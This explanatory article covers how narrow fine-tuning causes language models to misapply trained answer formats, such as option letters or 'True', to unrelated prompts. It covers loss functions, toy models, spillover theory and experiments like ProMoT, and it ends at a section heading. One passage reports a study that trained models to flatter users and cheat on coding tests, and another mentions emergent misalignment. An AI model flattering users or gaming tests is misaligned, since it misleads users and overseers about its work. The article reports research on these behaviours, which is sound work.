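# How Narrow Fine-Tuning Makes Language Models Misapply Answer Formats

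## Answer formats and how fine-tuning sets them

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A language model fine-tuned mostly on exam questions may treat an ordinary question as another exam question. Suppose a user asks such a model "What should I cook tonight?" and it lists four options labeled A to D and ends with the letter B. The model may know a great deal about cooking, but it has used the wrong answer format. An answer's format is everything about it other than its content, including length, layout, language, option letters, code, and tags. A model misapplies a format when it uses one it learned in fine-tuning on a prompt that does not call for it.

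Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) named this effect format specialization in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. It occurs when a model overfits to the format of its fine-tuning task, meaning the features the task's texts share, such as language, typical length and style, special tokens, punctuation and capitalisation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned mT5, a Google model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, answering only "True" or "False". They then showed it one worked example of a summary and gave it a news report about a Formula One race to summarise. Before fine-tuning, the model had responded with a summary, though it said Hamilton won the British Grand Prix when the race was the Italian one. After fine-tuning, it answered "True".

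A similar habit appears in a newer model, Rnj-1 Instruct from Essential AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that it wrote code even in answer to chat prompts that test safety or instruction following. They left it out of their comparison because their scores for it were well below the developer's own. They did not trace the habit to the model's training data, so a connection to the "True" case is likely but unconfirmed.

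### From raw text to a chat model

Developers train a chat model in stages, and each stage starts from the habits that the previous one left behind.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, papers and code, and learns to predict each token from those before it. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given the cooking question, it may well continue with a second question, since that is often what comes next on a forum. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens.

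In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts together with the answers they want and train the model to reproduce those answers. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes SFT as a common first stage of alignment pipelines, which train a model to behave as its developers intend. Preference optimisation usually follows. Developers supply a chosen answer and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without a separate reward model. The rejected answer can show the model a format to avoid, which SFT's example answers don't do.

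For example, the Allen Institute for AI pretrained Olmo 3, its open model family, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It then added 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on selected material such as mathematics, code and question answering, and a further 50 or 100 billion that included long documents. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning came after that. The midtraining data already contained instructions with answers, so a model can pick up an answer format before SFT begins.

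### What the SFT loss measures

Let *x* be a prompt, *y* the answer that the developers supply, *y*<sub>t</sub> the answer's *t*-th token, and *D* the dataset. The model has parameters θ and assigns probabilities *p*<sub>θ</sub>. The SFT loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the answers' tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\right)$$

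Training lowers this sum by raising the probability of each token in the supplied answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The sum depends only on the probabilities of those exact tokens, so training rewards the model for reproducing the answer's format as well as its content. The sum doesn't separately measure whether the answer is correct or whether its format suits the prompt.

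Suppose a question asks for the capital of France, Paris is option B, and the training answer is the single letter "B". If the model gives "B" a probability of 0.5, "Paris" 0.4 and everything else 0.1, the loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss would be the same if the model gave the 0.4 to "C", which is wrong. The loss penalizes a correct answer in another format as much as a false one, and training pushes its probability down just as hard.

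Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, describe the same property in a card game where the model must combine four numbers to make 24. Several formulas can be correct, but SFT rewards only those in the training data and penalises the others. Their measurements also show that a model can learn format and content at different speeds from the same loss. The model's format errors levelled off by the 50th checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training), while its accuracy under changed rules kept improving until about the 140th, mainly because its arithmetic got better.

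Developers can compute the loss over the prompt as well as the answer, as *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) notes. With exam data, this trains the model to write questions with options A to D, not just the letter of the answer. This could be one reason the model in the cooking example supplies the options itself.

### Training mixtures and the prompts they leave out

A training mixture is the collection of datasets, in set proportions, that developers use in one stage of fine-tuning. The SFT mixture of Olmo 3 Instruct, which *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reused for its own models, has 2,152,112 examples. About 14 per cent (302,406) come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot. Slightly more (310,572) are reasoning problems with checkable answers, and the mixture also includes large blocks of Python,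 mathematics and tool use.

Other mixtures are far more uniform. The instruction-tuning set in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) has 122,000 examples, all from question-answering benchmarks such as ARC (school science) and RACE (English reading exams). Each example contains a question, lettered choices, and the letter of the answer. This format is sensible for a research model used only for such tests.

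An everyday prompt is an open request of the kind ordinary users type, with no options and no stated format, such as a request for dinner advice, a fact, or help with an email. An out-of-distribution prompt is one of a kind that the fine-tuning data did not contain. Whether an everyday prompt is out of distribution depends on the fine-tuning mixture. The cooking question is outside the distribution of the 122,000 exam items but well within that of a mixture that includes 300,000 users' conversations.

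Counts of examples can be misleading, however, because the loss above is a sum over tokens, so a 300-token recipe contributes 300 terms and a single-letter answer contributes one. Even if half the examples in a mixture are exam questions, long answers may make up almost all of its answer tokens.

### The chat template

Chat software wraps every message in a chat template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the model's answer should start. Hugging Face points out that these tokens differ between models, even those fine-tuned from the same base. They normally stay the same within one model. In SFT, the marker that opens the answer followed every exam question, and it follows the cooking question too, so the model processes the same marker immediately before its first word in both cases.

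Models can also misapply template tokens. When Ettinger and colleagues included these tokens in midtraining data, the resulting models kept writing them into their answers, and the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. When they spelled out the template in ordinary text instead, the score was 46.02. They attributed the drop mainly to the scoring software failing to extract the answers, so the models could probably still do the arithmetic. The team removed the template from the midtraining data and left it for SFT.

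### Misapplied format, lost ability and requested format

A model may reply with only the letter "B" because it has misapplied a format, as in the cooking example, or because the user asked for exactly that. The reply can also hide the loss of an ability.

If a prompt lists options and asks for only a letter, a model that answers with a paragraph has used the wrong format. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) documents this mistake. The benchmark's standing instruction told the model to return only the letter, yet the share of bare-letter answers fell from 99 per cent to 70 per cent after SFT and to 10 per cent after DPO. To test whether a model is using a format because the prompt requested it, one can ask the same question twice, once for a letter and once for two sentences of explanation. The format changes with the instruction if it was requested and tends to stay the same if it was misapplied.

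Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns something new. For example, a model might be able to translate into German before training on exam questions, but be unable to afterwards, however the request is worded. Answering "True" to a translation request doesn't by itself show that the model has lost this ability, since it might still translate if the request were worded differently.

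One way to distinguish missing knowledge from trouble with the format is to ask for the same content in several formats. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) does this with a benchmark that puts each item in four answer formats. If a model solves an item in one format without guessing but fails it in another, it has the knowledge and the format causes the failure. A random guess on a multiple-choice question with four options is right a quarter of the time, so a correct answer to an open question is better evidence of knowledge.

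A test that takes more work is to retrain the model briefly and see whether the ability returns. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100 per cent to about 10. Next they retrained the model for a single pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, where it scored nearly 100 per cent. The retraining half did not contain the tested facts, so the model must have kept them. If anything, these figures understate the recovery, because the low figure counts only the first token of each answer, while the recovered figure requires the whole answer to be correct.

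Recovery shows that knowledge was hidden, but not that a format hid it. Zheng and colleagues, whose old and new tasks were both question answering, blame a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a task. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found both hidden and lost knowledge in the same model. As they trained it on new facts, its recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered without any retraining on them, and then declined slowly and permanently. They traced the collapse to a shared shift in the model's internal representations of the old facts, and the slow decline to changes specific to each fact. They point out that a single accuracy score cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge. It also cannot identify a misapplied format, which requires reading the answers and finding option letters, "True"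 or stray tags where something else belonged.

### Why developers train on multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions are plentiful, and developers can make more cheaply. Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite Reddit posts and comments from academic forums as multiple-choice questions. They ran a short trial on 10 billion training tokens, half of them from these questions. Compared with training on web text alone, this mix raised the score on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, by about three points, but lowered the average on tests of freely written answers by about one point.

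They are also easy to score, because a short script can compare one letter with the key. The cross-format benchmark, by contrast, had to rely mainly on a language model to judge its open and fill-in-the-blank answers.

Above all, they resemble the benchmarks developers use to judge their models. Tice and colleagues put a billion tokens of multiple-choice data into midtraining so that their models would know the evaluation format, and used the data again in SFT. Their main measure of misaligned behaviour was a set of two-option questions. The benefit of such training can be large. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 0.23, about chance for four options, to 0.66 after instruction tuning. The figures alone do not show how much of that rise came from better answers and how much from learning to name a letter.

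Developers who leave such data out can run into the opposite failure. Early versions of MANCELLE-3B, the model in *Steerable by Design* (2026), wrote paragraphs that contained the right answer when the prompt told them to reply with just a letter. The developers added synthetic items to the SFT data. One lists four short lettered statements and asks which letter belongs to a given statement. The model needs no outside knowledge to answer and only has to match the statement to its letter and write nothing else.

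## Theory: why a format shared by all training answers spreads to other prompts

A model uses the same parameters for exam questions and everyday prompts, so training on one can change its answers to the other. The SFT loss doesn't penalize these changes because it is computed only on prompts in the dataset. *InstructReplay* (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on 9,600 factual questions with answers of about 30 tokens. The models' median answer length on general instructions then fell from 190 words to 20. Asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence and used capitals.

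### A model with two parameters

Suppose a model only has to choose between answering with a letter and answering in prose. If *p* is the probability of a letter, the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Let them be

$$z = b + w\,x$$

where *x* is 1 if the prompt lists options and 0 if it doesn't. The parameter *b* affects every prompt, and *w* affects only prompts with options. At the start *b* = −4 and *w* = 0, so the chance of a letter is 1.8 per cent on any prompt.

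The model is now trained only on prompts with options, each answered with a letter. The loss on each example is −ln *p*. Its derivative is −(1 − *p*) with respect to *b* and −(1 − *p*)*x* with respect to *w*. Since *x* is always 1 in this data, the two derivatives are equal, and every training step raises *b* and *w* by the same amount.

| Log-odds with options | *b* | *w* | Chance of a letter with options | Chance of a letter on an everyday prompt |
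|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 | 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0 | −2 | 2 | 50% | 12% |
| +4 | 0 | 4 | 98.2% | 50% |
| +6 | 1 | 5 | 99.8% | 73% |

Setting *b* = −4 and *w* = 8 would have fitted the exam questions equally well and left answers to everyday prompts unchanged. But nothing in the data favours this solution, and gradient descent splits the change between the two parameters. The last row also shows that extra training keeps making everyday answers worse while barely improving the exam answers.

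Adding everyday prompts with prose answers to the data would eventually bring *b* back down. Suppose they make up half the examples. Because *x* is 0 for them, they don't change *w*, and they lower *b* with a strength equal to their current chance of getting a letter. That chance is tiny at first, so *b* still rises. The chance of a letter on an everyday prompt peaks at about 17 per cent, then falls as the exam questions raise *b* less. By the time the chance of a letter on prompts with options reaches 98.2 per cent, the chance on everyday prompts is down to about 3 per cent. With a smaller share of everyday prompts, *b* rises higher before it starts to fall.

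The figure of 50 per cent depends on the value of *x*, which is arbitrary. If prompts with options had *x* = 3, *w* would absorb most of the change, and the chance on an everyday prompt would end at 4 per cent. With *x* = 1/3, it would end at 96 per cent. The toy therefore shows that a format can spread, but not how far it will spread in a real model. Unlike the toy, a real model has billions of parameters, responds to many cues besides the options, and often starts with some tendency to answer lettered questions with letters.

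### Why the shared part of the answers matters

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Conditional Language Learning with Context*, give a more general reason for *b* to rise. They consider documents that all share a property, such as a medical topic. The same reasoning applies to answers that share a format *f*. If the format is evident from the answer, the log probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* splits into two parts:

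$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log p(f\mid x)+\log p(y\mid x,f)$$

The correct letter differs from question to question, but the format is the same in every answer, so a model can lower its loss on the whole dataset by making the format more likely in general.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 18 medical textbooks and measured the probability it gave to different topic words after "The text is about". Ordinary fine-tuning made medical words much more likely and other topics less likely. They then put a fixed sentence, "Following is an excerpt from a medical textbook", before every training document and computed no loss on that sentence. When they tested the model without the sentence, its topic probabilities had barely changed. A random string of letters and digits worked too, because the model learned to predict medical text after that string. The models still learned the medical facts.

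In *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, Zhang and Wu (2024) found that models learn topic and style quickly, with little capacity, and mainly at the beginning of a text. Facts took longer and needed more capacity. Topic is different from answer format, but style appears to behave similarly to it. In Jin and colleagues' card game, format errors likewise levelled off long before accuracy did. The beginning of an answer matters particularly for format, because opening with "B" already determines most of the format.

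Palit and colleagues built a small network that shows how such a shift reaches old knowledge. Each fact has a key, a vector that stands for its subject. All keys contain a common component, whose strength is α, and a part specific to the fact. When the network learns new facts, the internal state of every old fact moves approximately as

$$\dot h_{\text{old}}=-\alpha\,\bar\delta_{\text{new}}$$

where the last term is the average error signal from the new facts. If the new answers all lie in one half of the vocabulary, their errors agree and push every old fact towards that half. This is close to the role of *b*. If the new answers come from the whole vocabulary, the errors largely cancel and the sudden collapse of old facts disappears. Option letters are about as concentrated as answers can be, so the result suggests a strong common push, although Palit and colleagues studied facts and not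 formats.

Further training partly reverses the common shift in their network, which can't happen in the toy model. The network has a normalisation layer that keeps the size of each internal state fixed, so as the shift grows, the part of the state that distinguishes one fact from another shrinks. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them, so training reduces it. When Palit and colleagues removed the normalisation, the network never recovered the old facts.

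Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that when inputs are unlike the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant. This constant is the prediction that would do best on the training data if the network had to give the same one for every input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker internal signals, so the network's bias terms determined the output. For a model trained only on multiple-choice exam questions, the constant would be a probability distribution over A, B, C and D.

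Kang and colleagues tested eight datasets, only one of which was text, and found exceptions such as adversarial inputs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds that networks without normalisation or bounded outputs can diverge instead. A language model's output probabilities are bounded, but the model has seen many everyday requests in pretraining. A question about dinner may therefore not trigger this fallback, because it is familiar to the model even though the fine-tuning data contains nothing like it.

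### Mistaking the task

On another account, the model still has its old abilities but picks the wrong one. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, credit this "task inference hypothesis" to Kotha and colleagues, who also found, as Palit and colleagues note, that a different prompt can restore a lost ability. One can write the idea as a sum over the tasks *t* that a prompt might call for:

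$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_t p(t\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,t)$$

The first factor is the model's guess about what the task is, and the second is how it performs that task. Suppose a model gives the dinner question a 95 per cent chance of being a request for advice. If fine-tuning cuts that to 30 per cent and moves the rest to "exam question", the user will mostly get answer letters, even though the model can still give advice as good as before.

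Jiang, Li and colleagues measured something close to this split. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on six tasks in a row and tested it on the same knowledge in two forms. The model had to either continue "The capital city of Japan is" with "Tokyo" or follow an instruction to give the number of the right option. Accuracy in the instruction form fell by 10.24 points on average, while accuracy in the plain form rose by 1.93. The model kept the knowledge but became worse at applying it as instructed. The training tasks included summaries and code as well as questions with options, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of a single answer format.

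Jiang, Jiang and colleagues later intervened on the guess directly in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025). They gave a model worked examples of a task and found the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that mattered most for getting it right. The sum of those heads' average outputs is the task's "function vector". Adding it to the model's internal state makes the model more likely to perform that task.

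After fine-tuning had lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, adding HellaSwag's original vector raised them by 7.3 points on average. Subtracting the vector of the task that the model had just learned raised one score from 39.5 to 49.1. No weights changed in either case, so the model must have kept at least that much of the ability. The results for adding the vector come from the best of five layers tried, so they probably overstate the benefit.

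One of their findings is hard to explain with the simplest version of this account. If the model only misjudges the task, five worked examples should correct it. But after one sequence of classification tasks, Llama 2 7B Chat's score on HellaSwag fell from 57.89 to 47.37 without examples, and from 58.95 to 24.21 with them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had also distorted how the model infers a task from examples. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to refute, because both a recovery and a failure to recover can then support it. The mT5 model that answered "True" when asked for a summary also did so despite having seen a worked example of one.

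### The chat template as a shared cue

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the medical topic did not spread to other text because that text lacked the random string. But the same chat template wraps every prompt, so a format that the model ties to the template can appear in its answer to any prompt.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how learned behaviour spreads between prompts that share a template. They trained 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message). The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning more briefly, flattering the user and cheating on coding tests. Reasoning more briefly is the closest to an answer format, because it concerns length.

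They measured how closely each behaviour was confined to its training prompt by subtracting its average rate under other system prompts from its rate under the training prompt. Goblins learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, whereas those learned under some more unusual prompts stayed mostly confined to them. Behaviours tended to be more confined the further their training prompt lay from the model's default state, as measured inside the model before training, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues interpret the default state as a "persona", the ordinary helpful assistant, which the model's other roles share.

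To locate two trained behaviours, one involving goblins and the other cheating, researchers ran each trained model but replaced its internal values at certain tokens with those of the untrained model. Replacing the values at the template tokens that open the answer removed more of the behaviour when it had spread widely, while the system prompt's tokens mattered more when it had stayed narrow. This is good evidence that template tokens can carry a trained behaviour to unrelated prompts, at least in these two cases.

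An intervention by Zhao and colleagues supports the link with the default state. They first trained a model to respond to a "playful" system prompt as it would by default. Behaviours it then learned under that prompt spread more to other prompts. The gap between the training prompt and the others fell from 26.0 points to 5.6 for flattery and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins.

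Persona-preserving regularisation, a proposed remedy, adds a penalty to the loss when the model's output probabilities drift from those of a reference persona. In reinforcement learning, it cut cheating from 42–55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. Applying it to exam data would mean giving exam questions their own system prompt and penalising any change in the default answers. It is not yet known whether this would confine option letters to exam questions as well as it confined cheating.

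Two other papers show that a template changes how a model processes the same text. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that adding the template made models attend less to the user's words and more to their own earlier output. *As a Language Model* (2026) compared models with and without the template and found that they refer to themselves differently. Neither paper traced a new answer format to the template, but it would be easy to compare answers to the dinner question with and without it.

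### The geometry of spillover

In the toy, training on exam questions changes everyday answers because both depend on *b*. With billions of parameters one can't pick out a single *b*, but one can ask how much a training step for one prompt changes the output for another. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) breaks the effect of a small step into three factors:

$$\Delta\log p(y_o\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,\mathcal A\,\mathcal K\,\mathcal G$$

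Here η is the step size, and *G* is the gap between the model's prediction and the training answer. *K* measures how similarly the model's predictions for the two prompt-answer pairs depend on its parameters, and *A* accounts for the model's current probabilities at the observed prompt. When *K* is near zero, training on the example barely changes the predictions for the observed prompt.

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) also tracked this effect in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 examples. They measured how likely a model was to respond to one training question with the answer to another, and found that this probability kept rising throughout training. Rephrasings of the correct answer became more likely at first and then less likely. The mismatched answer gained probability both from its similarity to the correct answer and from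 training on its own question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some hallucinations, where a model answers question A with phrases from the answer to question B. A letter that answers thousands of training questions should gain even more probability, though the measurements used only prompts from the training set and so don't show how far the effect extends to new ones.

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning a model on some prompts unavoidably changes its behavior on other prompts. They call this fine-tuning spillover and suggest it may explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts.

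Their argument starts from the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each parameter moves slightly. Fine-tuning moves the parameters mainly in directions built from the Jacobians of the training examples. The overlap γ measures how strongly those directions affect the prompts one is worried about, taking the direction that affects them least. The theorem assumes that:

- training minimises squared error by gradient descent and fits the examples;
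- the examples are few compared with the parameters;
- the parameters move so little that the Jacobians stay almost constant (the "lazy" regime), and the Jacobians vary smoothly.

With outputs on their original scale, the result is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_x\left\|f_{\text{after}}(x)-f_{\text{before}}(x)\right\|^2\;\ge\;c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r_0\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

The left side is the average squared change in the model's outputs on the other prompts. On the right, *r*<sub>0</sub> is the model's initial error on the training examples, σ<sub>max</sub> is the most that a unit of parameter movement can change its outputs on those examples, and *c* is a constant. To remove the error, the parameters have to move by at least roughly *r*<sub>0</sub>/σ<sub>max</sub>, and each unit of that movement changes the outputs on the other prompts by at least γ.

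In the toy model, the Jacobian is (1, 1) for a prompt with options and (1, 0) for an everyday prompt. Training moves the parameters along (1, 1), and γ² is one half. If everyday prompts had *x* = −1 instead of 0, their Jacobian would be (1, −1), which is perpendicular to that movement. γ² would then be zero, and the chance of answering with a letter would stay at 1.8 per cent.

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model and on a small network with one attention layer, fine-tuning on 32 examples. As they raised the overlap between the two kinds of input from none to complete, average spillover rose from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in the linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the network. Penalizing parameter movement reduced the movement but did not eliminate the spillover. In one experiment, spillover grew as the other inputs moved further from the training examples.

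The theorem applies less directly to SFT than these results might suggest, because SFT uses log probabilities and exam datasets can hold more than 100,000 examples. More examples weaken the bound, because they add directions and γ depends on the least affected one. The lazy regime is easier to defend. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning is often lazy when the task is framed as predicting a missing word. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on how far a fine-tuned model can differ from its linear approximation. More fundamentally, the theorem implies only that outputs must change, not that they will change towards option letters.

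### Where the accounts disagree

These accounts overlap, since a change at the template tokens could cause a shift in the model's guess about the task. But they lead to different predictions about what would restore a normal answer to the dinner question.

If the model misapplies the format because it mistakes the task, it should do so less often when the prompt looks less like an exam question. On Kang and colleagues' account, the reverse could happen, because the output should get closer to the average training answer as the prompt gets stranger. One could test this by asking the dinner question in ordinary English, in an odd layout and in a rare language, and counting how often the model answers with a letter. The original model would also need to answer these prompts well, or poor comprehension could be mistaken for a misapplied format.

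If the template triggers the format, the question's wording should affect the format less than the template tokens around it. The fine-tuned model should then answer the same question in prose if the template is removed, or if the original model's activations are restored at the tokens that open the answer. The second test is more informative because removing the template may change the answer for other reasons.

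The shared-property account predicts that variety among the exam answers would help even without any everyday prompts in the training data. Suppose half of the toy model's exam questions have letter answers and half have prose answers, with nothing in the prompt to tell them apart. Training then stops when a prompt with options has an even chance of getting a letter. At that point *b* is −2, and the chance of a letter on an everyday prompt is 12 per cent instead of 50. Palit and colleagues' network also predicts that some of the damage could reverse as training on the same data continues, whereas in the toy model the damage only grows.

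If the geometric account is right, one could use the overlap between the gradients of everyday prompts and those of the exam questions to rank the prompts, before any fine-tuning, by their risk of getting exam-format answers. Two prompts that look equally unlike an exam could then have quite different risks, and a smaller parameter update would not necessarily prevent the problem for either.

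## Controlled experiments: models fine-tuned on one task

Researchers have tested how far a format spreads by fine-tuning a model on one task and then giving it different tasks. In some experiments the trained format replaced nearly every other kind of answer, while in others it only added a stray mark to the end of normal answers.

### Training mT5 to answer "True" or "False"

The mT5 model that answered "True" to a request for a summary comes from a 2022 experiment by Wang and colleagues, who counted such answers during training. They trained the 13-billion-parameter version on RTE, a set of 2,490 sentence pairs for the entailment task. At intervals they gave it trivia questions, each preceded by a worked example showing what sort of answer to give.

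After 300 training steps, 90 per cent of the model's answers to the trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99 per cent of its answers to requests for a German translation were too. By then it had gone through the dataset about 13 times, at 64 examples a step. The translation prompts shared almost no wording with the training prompts, and neither used a chat template, so a format can carry over to other tasks without one. However, mT5 writes a fixed marker before each answer, which could act as a cue in the same way as a chat template.

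To find out what the model learns first, Wang and colleagues compared gradients, which determine the direction in which a training step moves the parameters. They computed the gradient twice for the same sentence pairs, once with the correct labels and once with the labels shuffled at random. Because shuffled labels no longer depend on the sentences, the model can't learn from them which sentences follow from which, but it can still learn to answer "True" or "False". If the two gradients point the same way, the model is mostly learning the format.

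The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Here it fell from close to 1 at step 0 to about 0.2 by step 400. The SFT loss explains this fall, because the model at first gives both words a low probability, so every example, correctly labelled or not, mainly pushes it towards this pair of words. Once the pair has nearly all the probability, the model can only learn which of the two to choose, and shuffled labels don't help with that. The timing also fits the counts, which rose until about step 300 and then levelled off. The gradient test shows that the model learns the format early, and the counts are the evidence that the format spreads to other prompts.

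### ProMoT: putting the format in a removable prompt

If a model learns the format first, developers could have something else learn it and then take that away. Wang and colleagues call their version of this idea ProMoT, short for "prompt tuning with model tuning". It has two stages:

1. Developers freeze the model and train only a soft prompt, a series of 100 vectors placed before the input. The vectors act like words but don't have to match any real ones. They have too little capacity to learn the whole task, but enough to learn most of its format.
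2. They freeze the soft prompt and train the model with the prompt still attached. Because the prompt already produces the format, the model has little reason to change its own parameters for that purpose.

Afterwards, they attach the soft prompt to requests that need the trained format and remove it from all others. In the toy model, this would be like giving exam questions their own *b*, which one could later delete.

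Wang and colleagues tested the models on eight tasks they had not trained on, with one worked example in each prompt. The measure varies by task, but all scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning on RTE | ProMoT on RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB (entailment, answered "True", "False" or "Neither") | 46.43 | 73.21 | 66.07 |
| WiC (word meanings, answered "True" or "False") | 49.69 | 50.00 | 51.41 |
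| TriviaQA (trivia) | 17.58 | 0.15 | 17.64 |
| English to German | 3.97 | 0.00 | 2.02 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 6.41 | 0.00 | 7.02 |
| Average of all eight | 17.52 | 15.43 | 20.10 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average by only about two points because CB, which uses nearly the same answers as RTE, improved by 27 points. The model scored almost zero on the six tasks that need other kinds of answers. ProMoT avoided most of this loss and scored slightly higher on RTE itself (92.78 per cent against 92.06).

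In another run, closer to the cooking example, they trained mT5 on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions with options A to D, and the average on the eight tasks fell from 17.52 to 0.00. Even WiC fell to zero, although always answering "True" would get about half of it right, so the model must have almost stopped writing "True" and "False" on that task. It probably wrote option letters instead, but the results include only scores, not a count of letters. With ProMoT, the average was 17.40, and accuracy on OpenbookQA rose from 77.2 to 81.6 per cent.

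A fine-tuned model can carry the language of its training task into other tasks, as it can carry over a label. After training on English-to-French translation, mT5 translated a sentence into French when the prompt asked for German, and wrote in French when asked to summarise instructions for Amazon Prime. With ProMoT, the score for German translation rose from 3.97 before training to 15.52, so the model had learned something about translation in general. Ordinary fine-tuning had hidden this gain by making the model answer in French. But even with ProMoT, the score on news summaries fell from 6.41 to 1.49.

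The order of the two stages was essential. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together on RTE, the TriviaQA score was only 0.75, and with a fixed random soft prompt it was 0.83. The second result is surprising because Zhang and colleagues had confined a medical topic by putting a random string before each training document. The two experiments differ in model, data and the property learned, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

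ProMoT has practical drawbacks. It needed up to 5,000 steps of prompt training before 1,000 steps of ordinary training. A person or program also has to decide which requests get the soft prompt, which is easy if exam questions arrive through a separate service but harder if users type them into the same chat window as everything else. Wang and colleagues note that there is no guarantee of how much of the format the prompt will absorb. They tested only models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. One of them, Google's PaLM 8B, still lost 3.72 points on average after ProMoT training on French translation, compared with 8.29 after ordinary fine-tuning.

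A simpler change, ordinary fine-tuning on two tasks together, also reduced the damage. After training on both RTE and French translation, mT5 scored 15.76 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.15 after RTE alone and 0.03 after French translation alone. This supports the prediction that variety among the training answers limits how far an answer format spreads, even if none of those answers resembles the ones other tasks need. But the scores for summaries and German translation stayed below 1.

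### Llama 2 trained on labels and on text

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, ran similar tests by training separate copies of Llama 2 7B on five tasks. In three of the tasks, the model answered with a label for whether a review is positive, whether two sentences mean the same, or whether one sentence follows from another. In the other two, it wrote free text, either a summary of a news story or a question to fit a given passage and answer.

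The copies trained on labels scored almost zero when asked to write summaries or questions. They mostly wrote labels instead, even when the prompt included worked examples. These copies had seen only 2,000 training examples, twice each, so a model can start overusing a format without long training.

Yang and colleagues found weaker effects in other settings. A copy trained on one labelled dataset often did well on other datasets for the same task, as expected, since the format was still correct. Training on free text generally didn't harm labelling either, and training on summaries even made the model better at judging entailment.

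However, their labelling tests could hardly have detected a misapplied format, because they took the most probable of the permitted labels as the answer. A model that would have replied to a sentiment question with a long summary would still have received a label, possibly the right one. The tests between the two free-text tasks are more informative because they scored what the model wrote. Training on summaries had little effect on question writing, but training on question writing made summaries worse.

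The copies trained on free text also did worse than the original model on new datasets for their own task. Yang and colleagues suggest that free-text answers can vary too widely for a model to adapt to new data. Length may also have contributed. The XSum summaries used for training are one sentence long, while those in CNN/DailyMail, one of the new datasets, usually have several.

They also tested whether the prompts caused the failures. All their original prompts began with "###", which might have made every input look like the training task. With prompts that began differently, the copy trained on Amazon reviews started to produce usable summaries but still failed at writing questions. The shared opening therefore partly explains the failure at summarizing, as the account based on shared template tokens would predict, but it doesn't explain the failure at writing questions.

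In another experiment, they put worked examples before each input during both training and testing. Models trained on labels this way did better at free-text tasks than those trained without examples, but they generally became worse at the labelling task. Wang and colleagues had tried the same thing with mT5, using one example per input, and found no benefit for trivia, where the model scored 0.03. Training with examples may help some models, but it doesn't reliably keep a format from spreading.

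### Models trained on poems, recipes and mathematics

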